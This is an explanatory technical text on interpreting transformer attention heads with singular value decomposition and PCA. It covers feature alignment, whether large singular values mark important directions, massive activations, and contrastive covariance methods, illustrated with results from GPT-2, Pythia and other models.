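The fourth condition therefore already contains the formula for the singular vectors. In the informal version of the theorem, the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but the proof shows that training recovers a target matrix that Franco and colleagues chose to approximate this rule. Ideally, fᵢᵀWgⱼ would be 1 for the pair of interest and 0 for every other pair. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix achieves this, but their choice is reasonable because it comes closest in total squared error.

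An example with two destination features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), shows what the inverse does. C_f has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying its inverse by f₁ gives

C_f⁻¹ f₁ = (1, −0.75)

The dot product of this vector with f₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a token that contains only the second feature adds nothing to the score. Such a token would add 0.6 if the head read along f₁ itself. The singular vector therefore detects the first feature without picking up the second, but it differs from the direction in which the model stores the first feature. Its cosine with f₁ is only 1/1.25 = 0.8. For two features in two dimensions whose cosine is c, the singular vector's cosine with the first feature is √(1 − c²), which falls to 0.44 when c is 0.9.

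If the features are spread evenly in all directions, C_f is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular vector points exactly along f₁. The features don't have to be orthogonal. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, give C_f = 1.5 I, so the singular vector still points along f₁ even though the other two features overlap with it. In this example, the head only approximates its task, because the dot products of C_f⁻¹f₁ with the three features are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 instead of 1, 0 and 0.

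A separate theorem gives a condition under which the source features are orthogonal. It assumes that the QK matrix is fixed, one feature pair already matches its top singular vectors, and the second pair can move. The loss is the attention mismatch plus a penalty, (λ/2)(g₂ · g₁)², for overlap between the source features. If some arrangement minimises the attention mismatch with g₂ orthogonal to g₁, then every arrangement that minimises the whole loss does the same, because overlap would add a penalty without reducing the mismatch any further.

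The result depends heavily on the penalty, which is as large for negative overlap as for positive overlap. In the autoencoder, negative overlap adds little to the loss because of the cut-off at zero, which is why features form opposite pairs when there is no head. The theorem makes it plausible that features become orthogonal in the toy model but does not prove it for the toy model's loss.

### Unevenly spread features

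In language models, features are spread much less evenly than in the toy model. To measure the unevenness, Franco and colleagues scaled C_f so that its average over all directions is 1 and took the spectral norm of its difference from the identity matrix. The result is 0 when features are spread perfectly evenly. For GPT-2 small, whose true features are unknown, they used the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned in each layer. The unevenness ranged from 10 to 55 across layers, so one direction in each layer carried 11 to 56 times the average amount of squared feature length.

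They also derived a bound on how far unevenness can turn the top singular vectors away from the features. If the unevenness is e on both sides, the sine of the angle is less than τ/(1 − τ), with τ = 4e + 4e². A sine is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only when e is below about 0.11. GPT-2's unevenness is far above that.

Franco and colleagues therefore tested larger values of unevenness by experiment. They froze 20 features in 10 dimensions and stretched them all along one random direction, up to an unevenness of 50. They then trained a head on four feature pairs and recorded each feature's highest cosine with any of the ten singular vectors on its side. The mean stayed above 0.75 throughout.

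High scores are easy to get on this measure. Ten randomly oriented perpendicular vectors would have an average best match of about 0.61, so 0.75 is only moderately better than chance. Several features can also match the same singular vector. At the strongest stretch, a feature that started with a tenth of its squared length along the stretched direction ends up with a cosine of about 0.92 to that direction. A single singular vector near the stretched direction would then give most features a high score. The theorem for one feature pair predicts a cosine of only 0.43 between such a feature and its own singular vector.

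Multiplying a singular vector by C_f undoes the inverse in the theorem. In the two-feature example, it turns (1, −0.75) back into (1, 0). In the experiment, this correction raised the cosines considerably. But when the stretch is strong, multiplying by C_f turns almost any vector towards the stretched direction, where the features already lie, so a high corrected cosine is weak evidence too. In a real model, the researcher would also have to estimate C_f, which requires estimating the features they are trying to find.

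Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect unevenness in models of natural text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders to store which of 10,000 common words occur in Wikipedia passages. Unlike the features of the toy model, words don't occur independently. When the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions, words that occur together received similar directions, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" instead of interfering with it. This clustering was weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training also penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does.

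The proof of the single-pair theorem doesn't need independent features, as long as the tokens still vary in every direction. But correlation between features changes C_f. If a head attends to "December" but not to related words, its singular vector tends to leave out what "December" shares with them, so it matches the word's stored direction less well.

### When singular values are nearly equal

Even with perfectly orthogonal features, the singular vectors can miss them if two singular values are equal. Suppose that s₁ = s₂ = s, and rotate both pairs of vectors by the same angle θ:

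u₁′ = cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂, u₂′ = −sin θ u₁ + cos θ u₂

v₁′ = cos θ v₁ + sin θ v₂, v₂′ = −sin θ v₁ + cos θ v₂

In the sum u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ, the terms u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ each have the factor cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The mixed terms u₁v₂ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ have the factor cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0. Therefore

s u₁′v₁′ᵀ + s u₂′v₂′ᵀ = s u₁v₁ᵀ + s u₂v₂ᵀ

for every angle, and the matrix determines only the plane that the two vectors span. If a head in the toy model had two feature pairs with the same target score, the singular vectors could be the features or any rotated mixture of them. The head would compute the same attention weights in each case, so training would have no reason to favour the features.

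If the singular values differ slightly, the vectors are unique, but a small change in the matrix can rotate them by a large angle. Rotating the left and right pairs by θ changes the matrix by (s₁ − s₂) sin θ in the spectral norm, which is small when the gap is small. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013) give an example of this kind in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*. With a gap of 0.02, their matrix has the rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99), and its first singular vector is (1, 0). Changing the rows to (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) alters no entry by more than 0.01 and keeps both singular values the same, but it rotates the first singular vector by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71).

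A classical result, the Davis–Kahan–Wedin theorem, limits the turn. For a change E in the matrix, it implies that

sin(angle between old and new v₁) ≤ 2‖E‖ / (s₁ − s₂)

where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm. Bhardwaj and Vu (2023), in *Matrix Perturbation*, state the version for any singular vector, in which the distance to the nearest other singular value replaces s₁ − s₂. The singular values themselves are stable, since none can move by more than ‖E‖.

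The space spanned by several singular vectors can be stable even when the individual vectors are not. The stability of the space spanned by the first j vectors depends only on the gap between sⱼ and sⱼ₊₁. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) contains a version of Wedin's theorem that bounds the change in the left and right spaces together. If ten nearly equal singular values are followed by a large drop, a researcher can trust the ten-dimensional space but not the individual singular vectors that span it.

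Real heads seldom have such a clear drop. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, computed the singular values of every QK matrix in five models. In the median head of GPT-2, the first component accounted for 5 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm, and 49 of the 64 components were needed to reach 90 per cent. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the first component accounted for 4 to 6 per cent. For GPT-2, Lee's figures imply that neighbouring singular values in the middle of the list differ by only about 1 per cent on average. In the worst case, a change to the matrix of that relative size can completely mix two neighbouring singular vectors.

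The toy model largely avoids this problem because Franco and colleagues spaced out the target scores. Neighbouring scores differed by at least 12 per cent in most of the runs with four pairs, and by 4 to 13 per cent in the run with 20 pairs. It is not known how well alignment holds when neighbouring scores differ by 1 per cent.

The bound describes the worst case, and random changes to a matrix of low rank usually rotate its singular vectors less. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two with a gap of 8 between its singular values and added random noise of +1 or −1 to each entry. The classical bound allowed any angle, but the sine of the actual angle was nearly always below 0.2. The QK matrix of a GPT-2 head also has low rank compared with its size. However, the imprecision left by training may not resemble random noise, since training changes the weights in directions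 that depend on the data.

The problem is also worse in some heads than in others. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) associates concentrated spectra with retrieval heads, which search the whole text for relevant content, and diffuse spectra with streaming heads, which attend mainly to the first and most recent tokens. If so, individual singular vectors should be more reliable in retrieval heads.

When singular values are almost equal, the weights alone don't clearly pick out individual directions, but recorded tokens can help to choose among them. Lee also took the SVD of each head's table of attention scores on real text, after subtracting the mean score for each destination token. In the median head of each model, 2 to 11 components held 90 per cent of the variance. These are patterns over token positions, not components of the QK matrix, but they show that a given text uses few of the many directions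 available when the spectrum is flat.

### From the toy model to language models

The toy model's table T pairs each feature of interest with exactly one partner, which makes the singular vectors more likely to match the features. Suppose instead that a head with orthonormal features should respond to f₁ in the destination token whenever the source token contains g₁ or g₂. Its ideal QK matrix is f₁(g₁ + g₂)ᵀ, and the right singular vector is (g₁ + g₂)/√2, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each source feature. In general, when the features are orthonormal, a head's singular vectors combine them in the proportions given by the SVD of T. They match individual features only if T has at most one non-zero entry in each row and column and these entries differ in size. A head that matches every name with an earlier copy of the same name, at equal strength, doesn't meet the second condition because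 its non-zero entries are all the same size.

What counts as one feature is also uncertain. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a toy head to find the source token that matched the destination token in two hidden properties, each with several independent coordinates. They fixed the directions of the coordinates at random, so training couldn't make them orthogonal. The head still found the right token 99 per cent of the time in most settings. When it had enough dimensions, it treated each coordinate, rather than each property, as a separate feature. If the coordinates matter equally, their singular values are nearly equal, and individual singular vectors identify neither the properties nor the coordinates.

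One method looks for whole subspaces and uses data as well as weights. It compares queries and keys in examples where one property matches and examples where it doesn't, then takes the SVD of the difference between the two covariance matrices. When the head had enough dimensions, this recovered the number of coordinates in each property. Swapping the keys' coordinates within the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to another, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. Unlike the SVD of a QK matrix, this method requires the researcher to choose in advance which property to look for.

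Franco and colleagues studied only one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers share a residual stream with 768 dimensions, too few to give everything they read its own orthogonal direction. This doesn't rule out alignment, because a head's singular vectors need to be orthogonal only to each other. But when several heads use the same feature, changing its direction to align with one head's singular vectors affects the other heads too. Language models also learn by predicting the next token, with no explicit reward for reconstructing features, so the pressure towards orthogonal features may be weaker than in the toy model.

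The toy model also assumes that each token is a sum of features with fixed directions, which excludes features that lie on a curve, such as the months of the year. Franco and colleagues did not examine features directly in real models, and they acknowledge that some singular vectors in those models may align with directions that many features share instead of with single features. If singular vectors do align with features, a few components should account for the attention between two tokens. Their measurements in Pythia and GPT-2 test this prediction, so they support alignment only indirectly.

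## Does a larger singular value mean a more important direction?

The QK matrix of a GPT-2 head has 64 components, and sorting them by singular value takes no data and almost no computation. Components with larger singular values can affect attention more, but their actual effects also depend on the tokens. In some trained heads, the largest effects come from components with some of the smallest singular values, so researchers can't safely study the first few components and ignore the rest.

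### What a large singular value guarantees

Because a projection can't be longer than the vector itself, component k's contribution to the score, (x · uₖ) sₖ (vₖ · y), has a size of at most

sₖ × |x| × |y|

Among token vectors of equal length, the first component therefore has the largest possible effect, which it reaches when x points along u₁ and y along v₁. If x and y varied independently and evenly in all directions, components with larger singular values would also have larger effects on average, because each component's mean squared contribution would be proportional to sₖ².

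Another argument for large singular values comes from random-matrix theory. Training starts from matrices of random numbers, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of singular values to expect from them. For a large matrix with m rows, n columns (m ≤ n) and independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all singular values lie between

σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n))

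A random matrix with 768 rows, 3,072 columns and independent, mean-zero entries of standard deviation 0.02 has singular values between about 0.55 and 1.66. If the trained matrix has a singular value of 5, training almost certainly produced it.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B with this law. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the random range, while most attention output matrices stayed within it. In Pythia, the layer 20 value matrix developed many large outliers late in training, and the layer 2 value matrix had fewer and smaller ones.

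They then checked whether the outliers were related to the data. For each right singular vector, they recorded its highest cosine with any principal component of the activations entering the matrix. In layer 10 of BERT, this cosine was above 0.5 for outlying singular vectors of the MLP input matrix W_in, whereas it would be about 0.12 for a random direction in 768 dimensions. It was much lower for vectors whose singular values fell inside the random range.

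Deleting components gave a similar result. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia by size into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity sharply for every type of matrix.

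These results support using large singular values, but they don't apply directly to the QK matrix of a single head. Staats and colleagues decomposed the query matrix of a whole layer, which stacks the query weights of all the layer's heads. The order of that matrix's singular values is partly arbitrary, as it is for the W_Q of a single head. The Marchenko–Pastur range also doesn't hold for a product of two random matrices, so a QK matrix would need a different baseline.

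### When the smaller singular value contributes more

Suppose a head has two components with singular values 10 and 1. The destination token's projections onto the two left singular vectors are 0.01 and 2, and the source token's projections onto the right singular vectors are 0.1 and 3. The contributions to the score are

component 1: 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.01

component 2: 2 × 1 × 3 = 6

The second component contributes 600 times as much, because the projections differ by far more than the singular values do.

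In real heads, the singular values are often close enough that differences in how far tokens project onto the components can change which component contributes most. Lee found that the first component accounts for 5 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm in the median GPT-2 head, compared with an average of 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, per component. The first singular value is therefore only about 1.8 times the head's root-mean-square singular value. A component with that root-mean-square value would contribute more than the first if the tokens projected twice as far onto it on one side and equally far on the other.

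### Relative attention

Even a large contribution may leave attention unchanged, because adding the same amount to every source token's score doesn't change the softmax output. In the following example, a head attends over three source tokens, and the contributions have already been divided by the square root of the head's dimension.

| Source token | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Attention |
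|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0.84 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.04 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.11 |

Component 1 supplies 8 of the 11 points in A's score, but removing it would raise the attention on A from 0.84 to 0.91. Removing component 2 would lower that attention to 0.21. We therefore have to compare A's score with the others to explain why the head attends to A.

Franco and colleagues do this with a measure called relative attention, which Franco and Crovella had introduced in 2025. For m source tokens with scores ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ, the relative attention on token j is its score minus the average score of the others:

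rⱼ = ℓⱼ − (1/(m − 1)) Σ ℓᵢ, with the sum over all i except j

In the example, the relative attention on A is 11 − 8.5 = 2.5. Component 1 contributes 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 and component 2 contributes 3 − 0 = 3. The general formula for component k is the same as for the score, except that the difference between the source token and the average of the others takes the place of y:

(x · uₖ) sₖ (vₖ · (yⱼ − average of the other source tokens))

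If a token receives more than an equal share of the attention, 1/m, its relative attention is positive. Its exponentiated score is then higher than the average exponentiated score of the other tokens. That average is at least the exponential of the other tokens' average score, so the token's score must be higher than their average score.

A token with high relative attention doesn't necessarily receive much of the attention. With scores of 1, 3 and −10, the first token has a relative attention of 4.5 (its score minus the mean of the other two) but receives only 12 per cent of the attention. Relative attention gives all the other tokens equal weight, whereas softmax depends mostly on the highest-scoring of the other tokens. Decomposing the difference between two names' scores is a better way to find out why a head prefers one to the other.

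### Which components account for attention in Pythia and GPT-2?

If alignment holds, a few components should account for most of the relative attention, a pattern Franco and colleagues call sparse attention decomposition. In their toy model, this pattern appeared during training, but only for pairs of tokens that contained features relevant to the head. The size of each component's contribution also increased with the strength of the matching features.

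Franco and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M, using 130 checkpoints saved during training. They used a single IOI prompt in which Simon and Andrew work at a restaurant and Simon decides to give someone a basketball, so the correct completion is "Andrew". They examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to this task, each on the pair of tokens for which it matters. These heads included induction heads and name movers, which attend to the name the model should output.

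At the start of training, many components made contributions of similar size, but by the end a few dominated in most heads. The largest contributors often had some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only the components with the largest singular values would have missed them. Some heads stayed less sparse, perhaps because they use more features.

Franco and colleagues measured sparsity by dividing the square of the contributions' mean absolute value by the mean of the squared contributions. With 64 components, this ratio is 1 if all contributions have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero. The average ratio over the 12 heads fell during training.

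A few very large singular values could produce the same result, so they repeated the calculation after randomly rotating the left and right singular vectors, which leaves the singular values and the rank unchanged. The sparsity measure no longer fell, so the original fall depends on how the singular vectors lie relative to the token vectors and not on the singular values alone.

The sparsity could also come from directions onto which all token vectors have large projections, so the rotation doesn't show that the important directions are features. On the source side, relative attention subtracts the average of the other tokens, which removes most of what the tokens have in common. It doesn't do this on the destination side, so a component can contribute a lot because every destination token has a large projection onto uₖ, regardless of the text at that point.

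Franco and colleagues also counted the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to at least the relative attention. In the Pythia heads, the count was typically between 1 and 4 and fell during training. They tested GPT-2 on 128 IOI prompts with different names, objects and sentence templates. The count varied between heads but was small in most cases.

These counts are weaker evidence than the rotation test because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. For example, contributions of 5, −4, 2, −2 and 1 add up to 2, so the count is 1 even though the other four components also matter. If a head's 64 contributions were random numbers around zero and their total was positive, the largest two or three would be enough to reach that total about half the time. A low count is therefore informative only if the relative attention is much larger than random contributions would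 produce.

The Pythia result also covers only one prompt. It shows that a small singular value is not enough reason to discard a component, but not how often the smallest components dominate across ordinary text. Circuit-tracing methods avoid the problem because they rank components by their contribution on each prompt.

### Learning which components a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues let training choose the components. They gave every component of the QK, OV and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small a mask, a number mₖ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. The model's own weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the masks to minimise

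KL divergence from the original predictions + λ × the sum of all masks

The KL divergence is zero when the masked model and the original assign the same probabilities to the next token, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The second term, with λ = 0.00015, pushes every mask towards zero. A component therefore keeps a high mask only if the predictions get noticeably worse without it.

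In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of zero patches a component rather than deleting it: the component receives the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer. A mask m between zero and one gives it a mixture of the two, m × the original activation + (1 − m) × the activation from the other prompt. In the QK matrices, the mask only shrinks the component, because mixing scores from two prompts in one softmax could make a useful component look unnecessary.

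Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for three tasks. The first was IOI. The second was to choose the pronoun that completes a sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the third, called Greater-Than, the prompt says that a treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13…, and the model has to supply two digits that make the second year later than the first. The researchers counted a component as kept if its mask was above 0.01.

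| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The percentages are small, but the model has about 37,000 components. The masks keep about 3,200 of them for IOI, 1,800 for Greater-Than and 1,200 for pronouns, which is far too many to interpret one by one.

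The masked model reproduces the original fairly well on IOI and pronouns. On Greater-Than, the exact match is only 0.33. If this figure is the share of prompts on which both models give the same top answer, it could make the masked model look worse than it is, since any number from 15 to 99 would be correct in the treaty example. But without an accuracy figure, little supports the claim that pruning over 95 per cent of components has minimal impact on this task.

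Ahmad and colleagues also compared their learned selection of components with two others, the components with the largest singular values and a random set. This is the most direct test of whether singular values indicate importance. They report that the learned selection gives a much lower KL divergence than either, but the appendix they cite for details gives no numbers for the comparison. It is therefore unclear how large the advantage is or whether keeping the largest singular values worked any better than choosing at random.

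### The components of head 9.6

The masks for individual heads give more specific evidence. Ahmad and colleagues describe three of the 64 components in the QK matrix of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), a name mover in the IOI task.

| Component | What it mainly does to the scores | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | raises the first token of the text | 0.53 |
| 7 | raises names and lowers verbs | 0.64 |
| 28 | raises names, especially at first mention | 0.97 |

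Component 1 has the largest singular value, and its values for the first token are 20 to 25 times those for later tokens. Ahmad and colleagues found similar components in other heads and on other tasks. These components affect how much attention is left for later tokens. But if neither name is the first token, such a component adds about the same amount to both, so it can't help the head attend to one name over the other.

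Component 7 separates names from actions. Its average contribution was +3.5 for names such as "Jerry" and "Kevin" and −4.4 for verbs such as "went" and "gave". Component 28 had values of 4.1 to 5.7 for names at first mention and about 2.1 for "Kevin" at second mention. It also had values of 2.9 to 3.9 for "and", so it responds to more than names.

The component with the smallest singular value has the highest mask here, the opposite of what you would expect from the singular values. But Ahmad and colleagues chose which three components to describe, so these don't establish a trend across the head. The mask also measures how strongly the training objective resists shrinking a component, not the component's share of the attention score.

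Some of the other labels are based on small effects. In head 9.9, component 16 lowers the score of a repeated name by 2.31 on average compared with its first mention. After the division by 8, this makes the repeated name's attention weight only about a quarter lower than the first mention's. In head 10.0, component 20 favours the indirect object in 54 to 59 per cent of cases. Ahmad and colleagues compare this with the model's success rate, but that rate is 79 per cent in their results, and a random choice between two names would be right half the time.

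In the Greater-Than task, a component can look relevant and still get a mask near zero. Component 26 of head 9.1 gave its highest score to the last two digits of the year in 91 per cent of prompts, but its mask was 0.00003. Component 59 of the same head did so in only 82 per cent of prompts and kept a mask of 1, although its average score for the digits was higher (2.9 against 1.9). Several components in this head point to the same token, and because every mask adds to the penalty, training can drop redundant ones. The original model may therefore still use a component that has a low mask.

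### A large singular value with a mask near zero

The clearest evidence against ranking directions by singular value comes from the OV matrices in the pronoun task. The first component of head 7 in layer 11 writes towards "her", "she" and "herself" and has a singular value of 22.07, but its mask is close to zero. The first component of head 9 in layer 10 also writes towards feminine pronouns, and its mask is 1 even though its singular value is only 9.15.

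The difference lies in how the two components respond to the prompt. Before multiplication by the singular value, the average activation of the first one is 0.755 when the correct answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she". For the second, the averages are −0.273 and 0.652. Multiplying the differences by the singular values gives the change in what each component writes:

head 7 in layer 11: 22.07 × 0.019 = 0.42

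head 9 in layer 10: 9.15 × 0.925 = 8.46

The component with the larger singular value therefore distinguishes the two kinds of prompt about 20 times less.

The component is still active, however, and writes about 17 units in the direction of feminine pronouns on both kinds of prompt. Its mask can fall to zero without harm because the masked model then uses the activation from the other prompt, which is almost the same. Deleting the component instead would probably make feminine pronouns less likely on every prompt. A mask near zero in an OV matrix therefore means that a component doesn't help to tell the prompts apart, although it may still affect the output.

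Ahmad and colleagues tested the components with high masks by replacing their activations with the average from prompts of the opposite gender. On "he" prompts, the correct pronoun's logit was on average 2.5 above the other's before the swap and 1.1 below it afterwards, and 84 per cent of the "he" predictions changed to "she". On "she" prompts, the correct pronoun's lead shrank from 2.8 to 1.0, and 5 per cent of the predictions changed.

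Changing all of the predictions also required multiplying the singular values, by 2 for "he" prompts and by 5 for "she" prompts. Components with moderate singular values (6.5 to 9.2 for the listed gender directions) therefore affect the choice of pronoun, but at their normal strength they don't determine it on "she" prompts.

All these results come from GPT-2 small on short, template-based prompts. The masks also act only along the singular vectors, so if the model uses a direction halfway between two of them, the method has to keep both.

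### Small singular values that training produced

The Marchenko–Pastur law also gives a lower limit for singular values, which is above zero if the matrix is not square. A random 768 by 3,072 matrix whose entries have standard deviation 0.02 should have almost no singular values below 0.55, so a value of 0.2 is as much a sign of learning as a value of 5. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no singular value can fall below it.

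Staats and colleagues found such small outliers in the MLP matrices W_in and W_out of Pythia, in W_in of BERT, and in several non-square matrices of Llama. The singular vectors of these outliers also overlapped with principal components of the activations. In Pythia, this overlap appeared much later in training than the overlap for large singular values, which was already partly present after 1,000 updates.

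The deletion experiment confirmed that the smallest singular values of the MLP matrices matter. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values in W_in or W_out raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle of the list, even though removing the smallest values changes the matrix least in the Frobenius norm. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that removing values outside the random range generally does far more harm than removing values inside it.

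One possible explanation is that a matrix may shrink a direction in which activations vary a great deal and still pass on useful information from it. As in the arithmetic for attention scores, the size of the input's projection matters too, because a component's output is its singular value times the input's projection onto its right singular vector. A singular value of 0.3 and a projection of 20 give an output of 6, while a singular value of 1 and a projection of 1 give an output of 1. The overlap measure can't confirm this explanation, because it shows that a singular vector matches a principal component but not how much variance that principal component has.

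For the query, key and value matrices, by contrast, the damage from deletion fell steadily from the largest singular values to the smallest. This is compatible with the Pythia-160M heads in which the smallest components contributed most, because the two experiments measured different things. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the components from every layer and averaged the effect over long passages of text. Franco and colleagues asked which components made one head attend to one token. Components with large singular values can matter more on average even if singular value is a poor predictor of which components matter for a particular attention decision.

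### Small singular values after fine-tuning

Earlier studies disagreed on whether small singular values are worth keeping. Hsu and colleagues found in 2022 that they were important, while Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing some of them could improve a model. Staats and colleagues noticed that Hsu's group had fine-tuned its models before compressing them, while Sharma's group had not.

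They tested whether this explains the disagreement by fine-tuning BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds. When they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy almost to chance. According to the conference version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

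Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the model mainly through its small singular values, but the comparison alone doesn't establish this. Removing any group of components after fine-tuning should do more damage than removing it before, because only the earlier removal gives the model a chance to adapt. The ranking among the ten groups is better evidence, because all were removed at the same stage.

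They also warn that compressing a chat model could erase the training that makes it safe and helpful. That remains a hypothesis, since the experiment used a BERT classifier and did not measure safety behaviour.

### Directions with a singular value of zero

A direction can affect the output even if the unembedding matrix maps it to zero, because the normalisation before the unembedding rescales the whole residual stream.

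A toy model has two output tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0) for token A and (0, 1, 0) for token B, so the third direction has a singular value of zero. Its normalisation rescales every vector to length 5 without subtracting the mean. The vector (3, 4, 0) already has length 5, so the logits are 3 and 4, and token B has a probability of 0.73.

Now suppose an MLP layer adds 12 along the third direction. The new vector (3, 4, 12) has length 13, and the normalisation multiplies it by 5/13. The logits become 1.15 and 1.54, so token B is still more likely, but its probability falls to 0.60.

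Projecting the third direction through the unembedding gives both tokens a score of zero, so the vocabulary projection method would find nothing there. But removing the direction because of its singular value would change the model's predictions.

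## What does the same method find in activations?

The SVD of a weight matrix does not depend on the input text, so Gentile and colleagues describe the singular vectors of an OV matrix as features that the head can extract. PCA of recorded activations does depend on the text, because it finds the directions along which the activations vary over a particular dataset. Neither method shows which directions the model uses, since a head can have a large singular value for a direction along which no token's activation has a component, and activations can vary widely along a direction that no later layer uses.

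### Running PCA on a transformer

To run PCA on the residual stream, a researcher feeds the model a set of texts and records one vector per token at a fixed place, such as the output of layer 6. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C of these vectors, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates.

PCA first subtracts the mean from the activations (centring), which matters when they share a large common part. Without centring, the SVD describes the average of xxᵀ over activation vectors x, which equals C + μμᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix and μ is the mean vector. If μ has length 10 and the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, the first direction is that of μ, which shows what the tokens have in common rather than how they differ. The mean square along it is 101, compared with 1 along every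 direction perpendicular to it.

A researcher can record a single head's output as either the 64 numbers that enter W_O or the 768 numbers that come out. PCA of the 64 numbers is partly arbitrary because W_V and W_O, like W_Q and W_K, can change while their product stays the same. PCA of the 768 numbers doesn't have this problem.

### When one direction holds almost all the variance

A few extreme tokens can dominate PCA even after centring. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction, the others have a value of 0, and the variance along each of the other 767 directions is 1. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 93 per cent of the total, although 99 tokens in 100 have the same value along it.

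Trained transformers contain some extremely large values, called massive activations. They occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token of the text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), early layers add them to the residual stream, where they remain until late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. They are therefore most likely to distort PCA in the middle layers.

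Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect at the middle layer of ten models, using Wikipedia text. The first principal component of the centred activations held 99.9 per cent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97 per cent in GPT-2 and 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest of the ten. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 99.7 per cent in Qwen, so this remedy does not work for every model.

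The dominant direction also makes "variance explained" a misleading score. If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance and a method reproduces it almost perfectly, nearly all of the method's error lies in the other components. The fraction of variance left unexplained in those components is then about 1/(1 − w₁) times the fraction left unexplained overall, or about 33 times for GPT-2. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

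Removing the first component before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards reduced that remaining error in Qwen by 33.9 per cent. In PCA, the researcher can set the first component aside without changing the others. But the same extreme tokens may also have shaped the second or third component, so it helps to check which tokens lie furthest along each.

The dominant component reveals little about what a text says, but the model depends on it. Delisle and Tan connect massive activations with attention sinks, tokens that many heads attend to regardless of content, and cite earlier evidence that removing the weights behind these activations can severely damage a model.

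### Differences between paired prompts

Even without massive activations, the concept a researcher wants to study may account for very little of the variance. Suppose a token's activation is t + sw, where t depends on the topic, w is a unit vector in the sentiment direction, and s is +1 in a favourable review and −1 in an unfavourable one. If topics have a variance of 100 along each of ten directions perpendicular to w and to each other, plain PCA lists those ten directions first and w eleventh, with 0.1 per cent of the variance.

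The researcher can avoid this by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in sentiment, such as a good and a bad review of the same film, and subtracting one activation from the other. The topic cancels:

(t + w) − (t − w) = 2w

Every pair gives the same difference regardless of topic, so the first direction of an SVD is now w. The usual centring would reduce these identical differences to zero. To avoid this, one can skip the centring, or reverse the subtraction in a random half of the pairs so that the differences point both ways.

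If the concept has a single direction, averaging the differences finds it as well as the SVD does. The SVD is more useful when a contrast moves the activations along several directions. Both methods also pick up anything else that differs consistently within the pairs, such as prompt length.

Lee and colleagues use the same idea to study attention, in the method they first tested on a toy head. They pair one query q with a key k₊ that matches it in some property and a key k₋ that doesn't, and compute the contrastive covariance

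ΔC = average of q k₊ᵀ − average of q k₋ᵀ

Both terms use the same queries, so ΔC equals the average of q(k₊ − k₋)ᵀ. Anything the two keys share cancels out, as the topic does in the reviews. Lee and colleagues then count the components of ΔC needed to capture 99 per cent of its squared Frobenius norm.

The researchers applied this method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One experiment used attention heads that pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. One component was enough for each of five categories. When the researchers swapped two keys' coordinates along those five directions, attention moved from an item of the requested category to an item of another. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use information outside the five directions. Swapping coordinates in a random five-dimensional space had much less effect.

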